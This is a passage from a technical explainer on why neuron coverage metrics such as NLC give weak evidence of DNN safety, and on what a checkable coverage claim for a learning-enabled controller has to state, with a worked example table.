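A more detailed coverage criterion doesn't necessarily provide a usable measure of progress. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines NLC, a leading criterion based on how much neurons' outputs vary, both individually and together. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the score falls even though the tester has tried more inputs.

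NLC's developers proposed updating the score only when it rises. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the final score is 62.5, but if they come last, it stays at 100. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that the order could lower the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use the score to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues still consider NLC useful for guiding programs that generate test inputs.

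There is less evidence for reinforcement learning. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites a study of two controllers for the car-on-a-hill task that found no link between high neuron coverage and high reward. This is weak evidence about safety, because reward isn't the same as safety and the study covered only two controllers on one small task. After a seminar on testing and verification, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) concluded more broadly in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that testing based mainly on neuron coverage, input diversity or model accuracy provides limited evidence about the safety of the whole system.

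### What a supportable claim must state

A reader can check a coverage claim only if it specifies what the tester examined and how. It must first define the input set, including the limits of every input and the values of anything held fixed. For instance, a map of brightness and contrast applies to only one aircraft starting position unless the tester also varied the position.

The property needs to be defined just as precisely. The simulator's built-in score for the J-turn accepted a wider range of final headings than a stricter test did, and it included movement after the manoeuvre had ended. One pair of settings did best on the built-in score, with 54.2% successes, but none of those trials passed the stricter test.

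The meaning of a percentage depends on how the inputs are weighted. The J-turn controller had a reported success rate of 90% under its development conditions but 16.9% on the grid, which gave equal weight to every combination, including those with switching points that differed from the tuned ones. Neither figure measures the success rate in ordinary use.

A claim should also describe the sampling and stopping rules. If a tester plans 688 random tests and all pass, the failure-free bound applies. A tester who instead keeps going until 688 tests in a row have passed will eventually get such a run even if the failure rate is 1%, after about 100,000 tests on average.

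A coverage claim depends on assumptions about the simulator, the verifier and any limit on how fast the margin changes. In the J-turn study, the simulated car reached sideways accelerations that no tyre could produce on asphalt, while its body rolled only about a tenth as much as the real car's. Testing more grid points in that simulator would not have fixed these errors.

Finally, researchers must state what their coverage claim leaves unresolved. In a passage headed "What is not proved", Malik and colleagues explain that only samples support the outer part of their estimate, and that the check of the inner part relies on the accuracy of a mathematical library.

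For the toy problem, a tester could combine the earlier proofs with 1,000 fresh random tests in the unresolved area. About 68 of these should fail, because 0.08% of the square is unsafe but not yet proved so, and the unresolved area is 1.18%. A complete claim might then look like this:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Input set | Starting distances up to 100 m and closing speeds up to 20 m/s |
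| Property | This version of the controller avoids the obstacle for the whole simulated run |
| Measure | Share of the area of the input set, not frequency in use |
| Sampling and stopping rules | 1,000 uniform tests in the unresolved area, with the number fixed in advance; 68 failures |
| Assumptions | The verifier is sound, and the model and simulator match the vehicle |
| Proved | 98.7% safe and 0.12% unsafe |
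| Estimated | At most 0.22% unsafe in total, with 95% confidence |
| Unresolved remainder | 1.18%, known to contain failures |

The proofs alone could only show that at most 1.3% of the area is unsafe, so the random tests make the claim about six times tighter. In twelve dimensions, the proved share might be close to zero, leaving almost the whole box unresolved. The random tests would still put a limit on how much of the volume is unsafe, but the claim would also have to include how wide an unsafe region of that volume could be.
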